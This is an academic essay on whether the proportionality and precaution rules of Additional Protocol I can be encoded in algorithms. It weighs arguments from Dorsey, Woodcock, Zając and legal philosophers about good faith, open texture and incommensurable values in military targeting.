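# Whether Ethical and Legal Judgements Can Be Encoded in Algorithms: The Case of Lawful Targeting

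## What the law asks of a person who plans an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. It binds every side, whether or not its cause is just. Most of its rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. One of those rules forbids attacks when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive" compared with the military gain. The treaty gives no figure for what is excessive and no method for finding one, leaving the assessment to the people who plan and order attacks.

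People who plan attacks increasingly use software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets and predicts how many civilians a strike would kill. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such software could also make the legal judgement, or a useful part of it. Some hold that no formula or program can reproduce this kind of judgement. Others answer that programmers can encode enough of it to be useful, or that the software doesn't need to make the judgement if people make it properly before using the software. The answer depends on exactly what the law requires, and the treaty text is the starting point.

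### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows an attacker to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

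Both conditions must hold. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a report by an International Law Association study group, illustrates this with internet cables. A cable that carries military traffic contributes to military action, but if an attacker cuts it, the network reroutes the data at once and the attacker has arguably gained nothing. The group also rejected sweeping classifications made in advance. A house becomes a military objective when troops use it and a civilian object again when they leave, so planners have to keep checking. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use. How sure an attacker must be is less settled. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue against setting a single threshold of certainty, partly because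 targeting practice does not work that way.

An attack on a lawful target must also satisfy the rule of proportionality. This rule, stated in Article 51(5)(b), forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm (civilian deaths, injuries to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination) would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that would break this rule.

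The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an essay on the several legal meanings of proportionality, points out that civilian harm is not "excessive" merely because an attack would kill seven civilians and six combatants. Killing the commander of a major enemy unit might justify considerable civilian loss, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify none. The relevant advantage is that of the attack as a whole. If an army bombs air defences in one sector to make the enemy expect an assault there, the advantage comes almost entirely from the deception rather than from destroying the equipment. According to the essay, however, present law provides no basis for adding up the harm of a whole campaign and weighing it against the strategic goal.

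Lawyers also disagree about which harms to civilians count in the comparison. The Lieber Institute essay excludes inconvenience, as well as fear that falls short of terror. Other lawyers read "injury to civilians" to include mental harm and the slow effects of losing a water supply or a livelihood. Anyone who encodes the rule has to choose an interpretation before any weighing starts.

The third duty is to take precautions. Article 57 sets a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, followed by specific ones. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not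 military, or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. Quéguiner bases his inventory of these duties mainly on Article 57. He calls it non-exhaustive and ends it with the limits set by the word "feasible".

Under Article 57(3), when an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, the attacker must also pick the one that endangers civilians least. Because the advantage is roughly equal, the attacker only has to compare the danger to civilians across the options, without weighing it against military gain. This makes the provision one of the more computable in the Protocol, though somebody must still decide whether the advantages are similar.

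The duties apply together, but in practice a planner first establishes that the target is lawful, then reduces the expected harm as far as feasible, and finally assesses proportionality by asking whether the remaining harm is excessive. An attack can pass that last test and still be unlawful. Suppose a daytime strike on a headquarters would kill two passers-by, and no competent officer would call that excessive. If a night strike were feasible, would achieve the same result and would kill no civilians, the daytime strike would breach the duty to minimise harm. Warning civilians to leave an area also does not release a commander from any other obligation, as the *Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes. A program that checked only for excessive harm would not detect breaches of these other duties.

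### Good faith and the reasonable commander

Interpretations of "excessive" usually start from the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* by Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 1987. The *Commentary* explains the Protocols using their text and drafting records, and is influential but not itself law. It acknowledges that the proportionality test is partly subjective and leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", which they should exercise above all with "common sense and good faith".

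Good faith here means an honest attempt to apply every element of the rule to the circumstances known at the time. An officer who never asks who lives beside the target has not made that attempt, even if the street turns out to have been empty.

Honesty alone would be a weak constraint, since an officer with little regard for civilian life could sincerely consider almost no civilian harm excessive. In the *Kupreškić* case of 2000, quoted in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) observed that the treaty's wording "might be regarded as leaving the last word to the attacking party". They wanted considerations of humanity to guide how such loose rules are interpreted.

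A firmer answer came three years later, in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a general charged over the sniping and shelling of civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Under the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have had grounds to expect that it would cause excessive harm to civilians. The test assumes that such a person makes reasonable use of the available information. Military lawyers usually call this person the reasonable commander.

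The test is objective because it compares the officer's decision with what a reasonable person would have decided in the same position, with the same information and under the same pressure. If a commander's surveillance showed an empty warehouse and the commander had no means of learning that families had moved into the cellar, their deaths do not make the decision to attack unlawful. A commander who had a report about the families but did not read it fails the test, even if he or she sincerely believed the building was empty, because reasonable use of the available information includes reading the report.

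Military manuals also focus on the time of the decision. Under the US Department of Defense's manual, as quoted in the Lieber Institute essay, decision-makers are judged on the information available when they had to decide, and the Canadian manual refers to the "honest judgement of responsible commanders". Casualties that come to light afterwards matter only as evidence of what the attackers expected or should have expected. Townley observes in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* that civil society groups and the United Nations often lack access to internal targeting data and so frequently judge attacks by their effects instead. Without such data, a database of strikes and the deaths they caused does not show which attacks were lawful.

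Criminal courts require more before they convict. The judges in *Galić* required proof that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing the circumstances that gave rise to the expectation of excessive casualties. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers only harm that would be "clearly excessive". A planner therefore has to meet a stricter test to obey the law than to avoid conviction.

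### Why "excessive" is not like a speed limit

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule. The legislature has already decided what counts as too fast, so a camera can apply it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and someone must judge what is reasonable from conditions at the time, such as rain, traffic and children on the pavement. A rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it sometimes punishes a harmless driver or excuses a dangerous one. A standard can fit each case better, though two sensible people may apply it differently.

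IHL contains both rules and standards. The ban on making civilians the object of attack works much like a rule once it is clear who is a civilian. "Feasible" and "excessive" are standards. In *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, Wright concludes that no bright line marks the point at which harm becomes excessive. He also found that commanders and their legal advisers, despite their good-faith efforts, have too few institutional mechanisms and standards to help them.

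A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor listed questions that the principle of proportionality leaves open, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces the list. How much weight should military advantage and injury to civilians each get? What should be counted in each total, and over what period and area? How much danger must a commander accept for his own troops in order to spare civilians? A programmer could turn "excessive" into a fixed threshold, something like a speed limit, by answering these questions in advance, but the programmer or the ministry would have to choose the answers because the treaty does not provide them.

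### Where the questions arise in planning

A large air force divides these questions among several people and works through them over time. The United States plans strikes through a joint targeting cycle of six phases, and NATO uses a similar cycle. Doctrine treats the phases as overlapping, and staff return to earlier ones as information changes. The hypothetical case of an ammunition store in a warehouse beside a row of houses shows where the law applies in this process.

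In the first phase, the commander sets the objectives, such as silencing the enemy artillery in a district. The military advantage of destroying the store depends on these objectives. In the second phase, target development and prioritisation, analysts identify the warehouse and verify its use. The main legal issues here are distinction, the duty to verify, and the presumptions that apply in cases of doubt. If a second store in open country supplies the same guns, planners should choose that one instead under Article 57(3).

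The third phase, capabilities analysis, compares ways of striking. The duty to minimise harm fits most naturally here, because a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different hour may spare nearby houses. Staff also carry out collateral damage estimation, which predicts incidental harm based on the weapon, the target and the people likely to be nearby. In the fourth phase, the commander decides and assigns forces, and must judge whether the remaining expected harm is excessive. Some forces have used a casualty cut-off value here, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. This value is a matter of policy and does not define what the law allows.

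During execution, the fifth phase, the facts can change. If the aircrew sees a bus pull up outside the warehouse, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack may apply within seconds. The sixth phase assesses the result. Article 57 does not mention such a review, but a force that never compares its predictions with the actual harm will repeat the same errors in its next estimate. That is hard to reconcile with a duty of constant care.

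Armed forces reportedly use AI mainly in target development, capabilities analysis and execution. Much of this software is decision support, which analyses data or recommends actions to the people who decide on an attack. Autonomous weapons have no single agreed definition, but broadly they select and strike targets after activation without a further human decision. With a support system, the person who has duties under Article 57 still decides whether to strike after seeing the output, and the legal worry is how far that person relies on it. With an autonomous weapon, people make their last decision earlier, when they know less about what the weapon will encounter. The difference shrinks if an officer approves recommendations too quickly to examine them.

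### What encoding could mean, and what would make it faithful

To encode a judgement is to express it in a form that a computer can apply. There are three main ways to do this. An engineer can write explicit rules, such as one that rejects any strike plan that puts a hospital inside the blast area. An engineer can also write a formula that scores the expected harm and the expected advantage and compares the scores. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law sketches proportionality as an inequality of this kind, but notes that the two sides are not directly commensurable, meaning that they share no common unit. Finally, an engineer can train a model on past cases that officers or lawyers have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and let the model fit its own criterion.

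Human choices shape each method differently. People choose the conditions and exceptions for explicit rules and the weights for a formula, while a trained model depends heavily on who labelled the examples and which cases they saw. A working system can combine all three, for example by using a trained model to count people in drone footage, a formula to predict the blast, and a rule to send the file to a general.

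People who disagree about whether a program encodes the law faithfully often have different tests in mind. The least demanding test is whether the program reaches the same verdicts as a reasonable commander. One could check this by giving the same cases to the program and to experienced officers, but only if the officers agree with one another, which is uncertain.

A stricter test is whether a model reaches its verdicts for the same reasons as commanders. Suppose a model has learned from its examples that commanders usually approved strikes after dark. It might match their verdicts almost perfectly by relying on the hour, without considering that the streets were empty then. It would go wrong on the first night a festival filled the streets. The Commentary's appeal to good faith fits this stricter test better than the first, because an honest attempt to apply every element of a rule involves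 how a person reasons as well as what they decide.

The strictest test requires a responsible person to make the judgement. A program that made the judgement instead would fail this test, even if its verdicts were perfect and its reasons sound. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states have taken the identity of those people seriously. Switzerland, for example, made a reservation under which Article 57(2) bound only commanding officers at battalion level and above, according to a paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021). Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty's wording requires a responsible person to make the judgement or only requires somebody to ensure that the right analysis takes place.

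## The view that a good-faith assessment cannot be reduced to a formula

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2025) that a person must make the proportionality judgement. She treats proportionality as a last safeguard that applies only after precautions. She says the commander then needs legal reasoning, ethical judgement and a grasp of the situation, all of which improve with training and experience. Software may inform the commander, but she denies that fixed arithmetic or an algorithm can determine the answer.

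Dorsey spends much of the article warning that officers who work with numerical outputs may stop deliberating, which could happen even if their judgements could be encoded perfectly. She also makes the stronger claim that embedding ethical and legal judgements, "or portions thereof", in formulas and algorithms is "arguably not even possible from a technical engineering perspective". Later she writes that algorithmically guided systems "will always lack the flexibility" to deal with the qualitative side of military decisions.

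### What the claim rests on

Dorsey makes the engineering claim in a parenthesis, with a footnote but no argument in the surrounding text. She describes no failed attempt to build such a system and no proof that building one is impossible. In the next sentence, she draws on Pratzner, who has written about the targeting process, to make a more cautious claim that armed forces might partly automate lower-level functions, but that vetting, validating and nominating targets take time and deliberation. This claim is about how people should do the work, and it leaves open what a computer could calculate.

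In an earlier policy note, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey wrote that intuition and creativity "cannot be precisely replicated through computational programs", and referred readers to an article by the political theorist Elke Schwarz in a philosophy journal. A philosopher can give good reasons to think that judgement involves more than calculation, but showing that engineers cannot reproduce the results of judgement requires an argument about computation or a record of systems that failed.

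Dorsey quotes an existing formulation of the good-faith requirement, which says the law needs "a thorough assessment in good faith of all the different components" of a rule and of the circumstances at the time. She considers AI systems inherently limited in what they can bring to this assessment. An inspector could check whether a program's output is thorough, meaning that it leaves out no element of the rule and no important fact, but could not check for good faith from the output alone, because good faith describes the person who makes the assessment.

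Ioannis Kalpouzos gave the view a fuller philosophical defence in *Double elevation* (*Leiden Journal of International Law*, 2020). He argues that military technology lifts its users above the enemy, by putting physical and moral distance between them, and above themselves, because they come to see human weakness as the cause of inhumanity and mechanical judgement as the cure. In response, he revives an old philosophical critique of AI, according to which we should fear an impoverished intelligence rather than an all-knowing one. He concludes that the law of war should make room for subjectivity, emotion and imagination, and should not be reduced to an algorithm. This is a conclusion about what the law ought to be, so a lawyer who accepts it still has to show that the rule in Article 51, as states wrote it, already has this character.

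Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law, treats legal reasoning as a social practice in which people make claims about how a norm applies to the facts, and others accept or reject those claims by shared standards of argument. Commanders learn what counts as reasonable by training and making decisions within that practice. A machine-learning model instead measures how well a new case fits correlations in its training data, so although it may reach the same answer as a commander, it does so by a different process. Woodcock concludes that software that recommends a verdict on proportionality is not fit for purpose. She is less categorical about software that only supplies information, but warns that its errors and biases can also shape legal reasoning. Anna Rosalie Greipl similarly writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that probabilistic logic "differs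 significantly from human normative logics of reasoning".

Woodcock also objects to asking whether machines could comply with IHL better than people do, because doing so assumes that only results matter. In her view, the law also protects civilians by requiring decisions of a certain quality, so a program that merely matched a commander's verdicts would not encode it faithfully. It is less clear how permanent she thinks the obstacle is. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), a summary of her article, reports that these systems "currently lack the capacity" for the judgements the rule requires. Yet some of her reasons would apply however much the systems improved, such as her point that people value human life because they are themselves sentient and mortal.

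Four arguments run through this literature, often within the same paragraph. They differ a good deal in how much computation they would rule out.

### Open texture

In 1958 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked readers to imagine a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but the word "vehicle" does not decide whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that no drafter can remove the penumbra, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in situations they never imagined. Someone therefore has to choose how the rule applies when such a situation arises.

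The drafters of Additional Protocol I had the same difficulty in 1977. They wrote about damage to civilian "objects", and lawyers now disagree about whether an attack that erases civilian data damages an object. The argument against encoding runs as follows:

1. General words such as "excessive" and "object" leave some future cases unsettled.
2. A program can apply only criteria that somebody fixed beforehand.
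3. An unsettled case needs a fresh choice, which such criteria cannot supply.

Therefore no program can apply the rule faithfully in every case.

The obvious reply is that people apply vague words too. An officer who faces an unsettled case brings to it habits and training acquired before it arose. If the law is unsettled, a program's verdict contradicts it no more than the officer's does. Many cases are also clear. Hart thought that even loose standards such as due care have plain cases at the extremes, and any competent officer would know not to destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one army cook.

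A program might therefore decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person, if it can tell them apart. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, showed why that is difficult in his reply to Hart. He imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a "vehicle" in the ordinary sense, but anyone who understands why the park bans vehicles would hesitate to apply the ban. A program that classified objects by their outward features would ban the truck without referring the case to a person.

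Open texture is a good reason to reject a fixed list of conditions that runs without revision or supervision. It does not rule out computation in general, because a system might revise its criteria or take account of a rule's purpose. Only testing can establish whether a given system does this well enough. An objection about authority remains, because whoever decides an unsettled case makes a little new law, and Article 57 leaves that choice to those who plan or decide upon an attack, not to a software supplier who wrote the criteria years earlier.

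### Incommensurable values

In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988), the US Supreme Court had to weigh a state's interest in one of its laws against the burden that the law placed on trade between states. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the exercise made no sense. It was, he wrote, like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Lawyers make the same complaint about proportionality:

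1. Civilian lives and military advantage share no common unit.
2. A formula that weighs one against the other needs a common unit or an exchange rate.
3. The law provides neither.

Therefore whoever writes the formula adds something that the law does not contain.

People nevertheless choose between incommensurable goods all the time. Someone can decide to train as a doctor rather than a violinist without a unit that measures both lives. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that lack a common unit from options that cannot be compared. No unit measures creativity in both music and sculpture, but Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. Similarly, a commander can know that destroying one parked motorcycle does not justify killing twenty civilians. The rule may require little more than this. Harvard University's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research,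 in its commentary to a manual on air and missile warfare, interprets "excessive" as a significant imbalance between harm and advantage. An officer can often recognise such an imbalance without measuring either side.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options "incommensurable" when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. He proposed testing for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose a commander, after honest reflection, finds that striking a bridge, which is expected to kill four civilians, is neither better nor worse than leaving it alone. The staff then find a way to strike it that is expected to kill three. If the original options had been equally good, this improvement would make striking better, so if the commander still finds neither option better, the original options were not equally good.

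No single value function can represent that pattern. Let *v*(S) be the score of the original strike, *v*(N) the score of not striking and *v*(S⁺) the score of the improved strike. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if neither original option is better, *v*(S) = *v*(N). The improved strike is better than the original, so *v*(S⁺) > *v*(S), and hence *v*(S⁺) > *v*(N). The formula therefore ranks the improved strike above not striking, which the commander has denied.

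However, a computer can compare options without reducing everything to one score. It can use several value functions, each giving civilian life a different weight, and rank one option above another only when every function does. Otherwise it leaves the two unranked. Such a program can reproduce Raz's pattern without fixing a single weight, although somebody still has to choose the range of weights. Incommensurability, even in Raz's strong sense, therefore rules out a short formula that turns harm and advantage into a single number, but not a program that leaves some options unranked.

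Those unranked cases still need a decision. Chang calls such options "on a par" and thinks a person can settle the matter by committing to one. A program can also pick an option, but its pick is not obviously a commitment that anyone can answer for. Scalia's conclusion was also about who should decide. He wanted judges to leave the weighing to Congress, which implies that he thought someone could do it.

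A different difficulty comes from Gunneflo and Noll (2023), whom Dorsey cites in her history of quantification in targeting. In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, they hold that AI decision support fits the "inner structure of proportionality thinking" particularly well, because both build on cost-benefit analysis. Their work supports Dorsey's account of how calculation spread through military practice, but it is in tension with the claim that calculation is foreign to the rule. If lawyers already think about proportionality in terms of costs and benefits, software extends a habit that the rule itself encourages.

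### Context

Rain keeps shoppers away from an open-air market, which is a reason to strike a target beside the market while it is raining. Rain also drives people into a covered railway station, which is a reason not to strike a target beside the station. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy generalises from examples like these that a fact favouring an action in one situation may count against it in another, so nobody can give the fact a fixed weight.

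Woodcock applies a similar thought to targeting. Commanders have to work out which facts are relevant, for instance whether people near the target have lost their protection by taking part in the fighting, or how much a strike on a base beside vital infrastructure would really achieve. She denies that more data would solve the problem, because what a fact means depends on a background that includes the history of the conflict and the aims and limits of the force. Her argument has roughly this form:

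1. Which way a fact counts, and how much, depends on the other facts.
2. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.
3. A program responds only to facts that its designers gave it some means of registering.

Therefore a program will sometimes miss the fact that decides the case.

A function can take context as input, so a formula can allow for facts whose significance changes with context, but a simple points system cannot. Let *r* be 1 if it is raining and 0 if it is dry, and let *s* be 1 if the target is beside the station and 0 if it is beside the market. A points system would estimate the number of people nearby as *a* + *br* + *cs*. Rain changes this estimate by *b* in both places, so the formula cannot represent rain reducing the number of people at the market while increasing the number at the station.

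Adding the product *rs* to the formula fixes this by letting the effect of rain depend on the place. With the formula 100 − 60*r* − 50*s* + 150*rs*, rain reduces the number of people near the market from 100 to 40 and raises the number near the station from 50 to 140. Engineers routinely use such terms, and many trained models learn similar dependencies without anyone writing them in.

The claim that nobody can list every relevant fact is harder to answer. The formula above has no term for a curfew or a funeral, and its estimate would be wrong on the day of either. Adding variables would help but would not guarantee completeness. People miss things too. A commander at headquarters reads reports that others compiled in standard formats, and the law judges the commander on the information reasonably available. But a person can ask about something the standard format doesn't cover. For example,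 an analyst who was never told to look for shoes can notice thirty pairs outside a supposedly empty building and wonder whose they are.

The size of that advantage depends on the system and the task. Because context matters, a fixed points system cannot make the assessment, and planners have reason to distrust any program in conditions its designers never tested. But this would rule out algorithms permanently only if people alone could notice the unexpected, and neither Dorsey nor Woodcock shows that.

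### Good faith as a quality of a person

Two officers receive the same printout, which predicts three civilian deaths. One of them checks the age of the images behind the estimate, asks who lives next door and considers whether the target is worth the cost. The other has already decided to strike and files the printout as cover. Both may order the same attack, but only the officer who asked the questions has assessed it in good faith. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

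1. The law requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to assess it in good faith.
2. Good faith is honesty in deliberation, so only someone who deliberates can have it.
3. A program's output does not deliberate.

Therefore no output, however accurate, is a good-faith assessment.

In the ICRC blog post *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), Wen Zhou and Greipl warn that someone might launch an attack because of a system's recommendation, "rather than actually assessing the attack's lawfulness". *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), on the same blog, argues on psychological grounds for leaving the assessment to people, because flexible moral reasoning requires emotions. Woodcock quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur, who wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so cannot grasp what it means to take a life.

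These writers disagree about what the person contributes. According to Greipl, experts in IHL tend to imagine an ideal decision-maker who is rational, free of emotion and personal bias, and in control of the technology. She thinks real people do not fit this picture. If emotion is essential to moral judgement, a decision-maker without it would not be ideal. If emotion mainly distorts judgement, the case for a human decision needs some other basis, such as responsibility. Either way, measuring an actual program against an ideal commander biases the comparison against the program.

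The best reply to the argument from good faith is that courts judge conduct by its reasonableness, as the judges did in *Galić*. Because a court cannot look inside an officer's mind, it examines which reports the officer had, what the officer did with them and whether the decision falls within the range that competent officers would accept. If lawfulness depends on these external factors, an attack based on a program's sound assessment might meet the same standard.

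That reply shows how courts find a breach, but it does not remove the duty to assess, just as a surgeon must think before operating even if a patient would have trouble proving otherwise. The *Galić* test also requires reasonable use of the available information, and an officer who accepts a system's verdict without asking how the system reached it has made little use of that information. Reasonable use may well include relying on a tested instrument for part of the analysis, as commanders already rely on their staff. The reply is therefore a strong argument against forbidding that reliance, but it does little to refute the view that somebody must still assess the attack as a whole.

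Of the arguments for the view, only the one from good faith would rule out every program as a replacement for the commander, from a one-line formula to a system far better than any that now exists, because it does not depend on how well the program works. For the same reason, the argument has little to do with computers. If a commander signed a brilliant legal adviser's memo unread, the memo would not be the commander's good-faith assessment either. Anyone who replied that a future machine could itself deliberate honestly would have to show that the machine can be one of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", with the responsibility that the role carries.

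### What "always" would require

The engineering claim needs to be tested separately, and Dorsey's description of the technology does not support it. She writes that machine-learning models work through "probabilistic modelling", but elsewhere in the article she attributes their trouble with uncertainty, deception and incomplete intelligence to "deterministic data processing". In the policy note she goes further and writes that such processing "disallows any kind of uncertainty".

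A process is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. A model is probabilistic if it represents uncertainty with probabilities. A program can be both, so determinism does not prevent it from handling uncertainty. For example, a weather program can calculate a 70 per cent chance of rain from fixed data and fixed equations.

A deterministic calculation can take account of both uncertainty and deception. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that a warehouse does or does not contain weapons, and an informant then reports weapons there. If the informant would make that report in 80 per cent of cases where weapons were present and in 20 per cent of cases where they were not, the probability of weapons rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the analysts suspect that the enemy is feeding the informant false reports, they might raise the 20 per cent to 60, and the probability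 of weapons is then only about 57 per cent. The calculation is still limited by the difficulty of listing everything that might matter, because somebody had to think of the deception and estimate how likely it was.

One could try to prove mathematically that software will "always" fall short. Such proofs exist for some tasks. Alan Turing's work of 1936, for example, led to the result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. But such a proof needs an exact definition of the task, and those who hold that "excessive" has open texture deny that the proportionality judgement has one.

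There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a proof about verdicts alone could succeed. If everything a commander may consider fits into a file of at most a million characters, the number of possible files is enormous but finite. A table listing an acceptable verdict for each file would count as a program, and any such table is computable in the mathematical sense. Nobody could ever compile it, but because it could exist in principle, the remaining question is whether anyone could find, build and check a suitable program. If the right verdict depends on something outside the file, a commander who has only the file cannot reach it reliably either.

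Scientists and philosophers have disputed for decades whether the human brain does something no machine can imitate, and neither Dorsey nor Woodcock tries to establish that it does. A record of failed systems would be more relevant, but it would support a claim only about those systems and perhaps about similar ones in the near future. That evidence could justify the word "currently" in the Asser Institute's summary, but not "always". The good-faith argument can justify "always", since no advance in accuracy would turn an output into an honest person, but it rests on an interpretation of the law rather than on engineering.

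The words "or portions thereof" are the weakest part of the claim. A program can apply a ban on plans that endanger a hospital, or make the comparison in Article 57(3). Both are portions of a legal judgement, and Dorsey accepts that quantitative tools may aid a commander. Her doubt is stronger if limited to the weighing of expected harm against military advantage. Even there, a program might match the verdicts of competent officers, though it could not take over their duty to assess. Whether any program does match them has to be tested by experiment.

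## The views that enough can be encoded, or that the machine need not judge

A commander's responsibility for an attack leaves open how much of the work behind the decision a program could do. Some engineers and philosophers think it could do a great deal. Other writers think the question is misplaced, because the law governs the people who use weapons and never required a weapon to judge anything. The two replies often appear in the same article, but they depend on different facts. A program that takes over part of the assessment has to get that part right, whereas a weapon that judges nothing is acceptable only if a person has already judged the attack and can predict what the weapon will do.

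### Dividing the assessment

Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences who writes about the ethics rather than the law of autonomous weapons, divides a proportionality judgement into three tasks: estimating the incidental harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do these tasks, so a commander who takes the harm estimate from analysts can still validly judge whether that harm is excessive. Otherwise, he points out, lawyers and ethicists could not judge even hypothetical cases, since few of them can calculate the damage a bomb would do to a building.

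He thinks software can estimate harm as well as human analysts, or much better, because the task is "physics, not ethics". Armed forces already use such software, and even sceptics about autonomous weapons accept that machines can do the basic calculation. Indirect harm is more difficult to estimate. Suppose a strike on a bridge also damages a power plant, and civilians die in the blackout because they cannot phone for an ambulance. Zając thinks those deaths count. He proposes a database of essential infrastructure, with restrictions on striking the listed sites or anything near them. That is a sensible precaution, but it avoids estimating indirect harm, and a planner with a strong reason to hit the bridge still needs that estimate. Physics also cannot settle who will be in a building at three in the afternoon, or whether mental injury counts as harm.

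Zając is much less hopeful about calculating military advantage. Commanders can seldom say how many lives an attack will save, and the value of destroying a tank depends on whether it blocks the road that the next offensive will use. He finds the calculation simpler for a platoon, whose gains are mostly enemy losses and ground taken. But he says only senior commanders understand what an important target is worth. The losses and ground that a platoon can count may therefore be a poor guide to military advantage.

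In *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, the Norwegian military lawyer Johansen (2018) suggests another way to divide the work between commander and machine. A commander who wants control of the air may need to destroy air defences, command posts and airfields. Johansen leaves the commander to judge the relative importance of these targets, but thinks a machine may be better at predicting whether a particular munition will succeed against each.

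Zając considers the remaining task, deciding what is excessive, beyond any software that lacks human-level intelligence and a general understanding of the world. Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers have proposed something more ambitious, a formal model of a military device that would check the legal conditions itself. Zając's division supports the more modest conclusion that a program can supply some of the inputs to a judgement that people still make.

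Even this has a drawback, because the tasks are less separate than the division implies. An estimate of three deaths means something different when the analysts are confident than when the true number could be twenty. If the software passes on only the figure three, the person deciding whether the harm is excessive lacks information relevant to that decision.

### Weights that nobody can state

Critics object that a program needs a measure of how much military gain justifies a given number of civilian deaths, and that the law provides none. The usual reply is that commanders cannot state the measure they use either, so it's unfair to require a program to have one.

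Zając discusses a case that shows how people judge without such a rate. An American captain was under fire and had two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. Both died. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. He adds that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate, because the comparison cannot be that precise. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's ratio would permit the captain's decision. Zając infers that it would not have permitted the missiles if the building had held two mothers with two children each.

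He thinks greater precision would be absurd. Someone who said that saving one life justified making seven families homeless, but not eight, would seem insane. Reasonable answers to such questions can differ by a factor of ten or more. This seems to help those who want to encode the judgement, since a program's answer would only have to fall within a wide range.

Zając rejects that inference. People's difficulty in explaining their intuitions does not show that software has the understanding behind them. The reply still defeats the objection that a program is unfit simply because nobody can prove its weights correct, but it does not address the difference in scale. A commander's unstated weight affects the attacks that commander decides and may shift when a colleague objects, whereas a weight in software applies to every strike until someone changes it. A mistake that one officer might make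 once therefore becomes the practice of a whole force. Johansen similarly suggests that systemic errors by machines fit the law less well than tragic accidents do.

Writing a weight down opens it to inspection. Reviewers can read an explicit test before a war, run it on past cases, alter it and run it again, which they cannot do with a colonel's judgement. Vague wording gives commanders more room to justify their actions afterwards. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who observes that commanders defending a decision can appeal to their own experience and judgement. The lawyer Judith Gardam, whom Zając cites, thinks the lack of precision favours the military over civilians.

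However, an audit cannot confirm that a limit of five expected deaths per strike was lawful for those targets, even if it can confirm that the program never exceeded that limit.

### The comparison with real commanders

Supporters of encoding also say that critics should compare machines with the people who actually fight, not with an ideal officer. Citing other scholars, Zając writes that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the moves they prefer and to value their own troops above civilians, especially enemy civilians. Even a pilot with a fixed limit on civilian harm may lower the estimate so that the strike can go ahead. A program that compares an estimate with a limit has no stake in the result. Zając adds that an autonomous weapon does not suffer the stress of combat, and that an army can let it hold fire until the enemy shoots first, because no soldier dies if it is lost.

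These advantages do not all come from encoding a judgement. A remotely controlled drone is equally expendable, although a person makes every decision. Freedom from fear matters most in a trench and least in a headquarters, where staff may have days to plan a strike. Bias can also enter through the limit. If a commander overrates a target and so allows ten deaths instead of three, the program will consistently apply the inflated limit.

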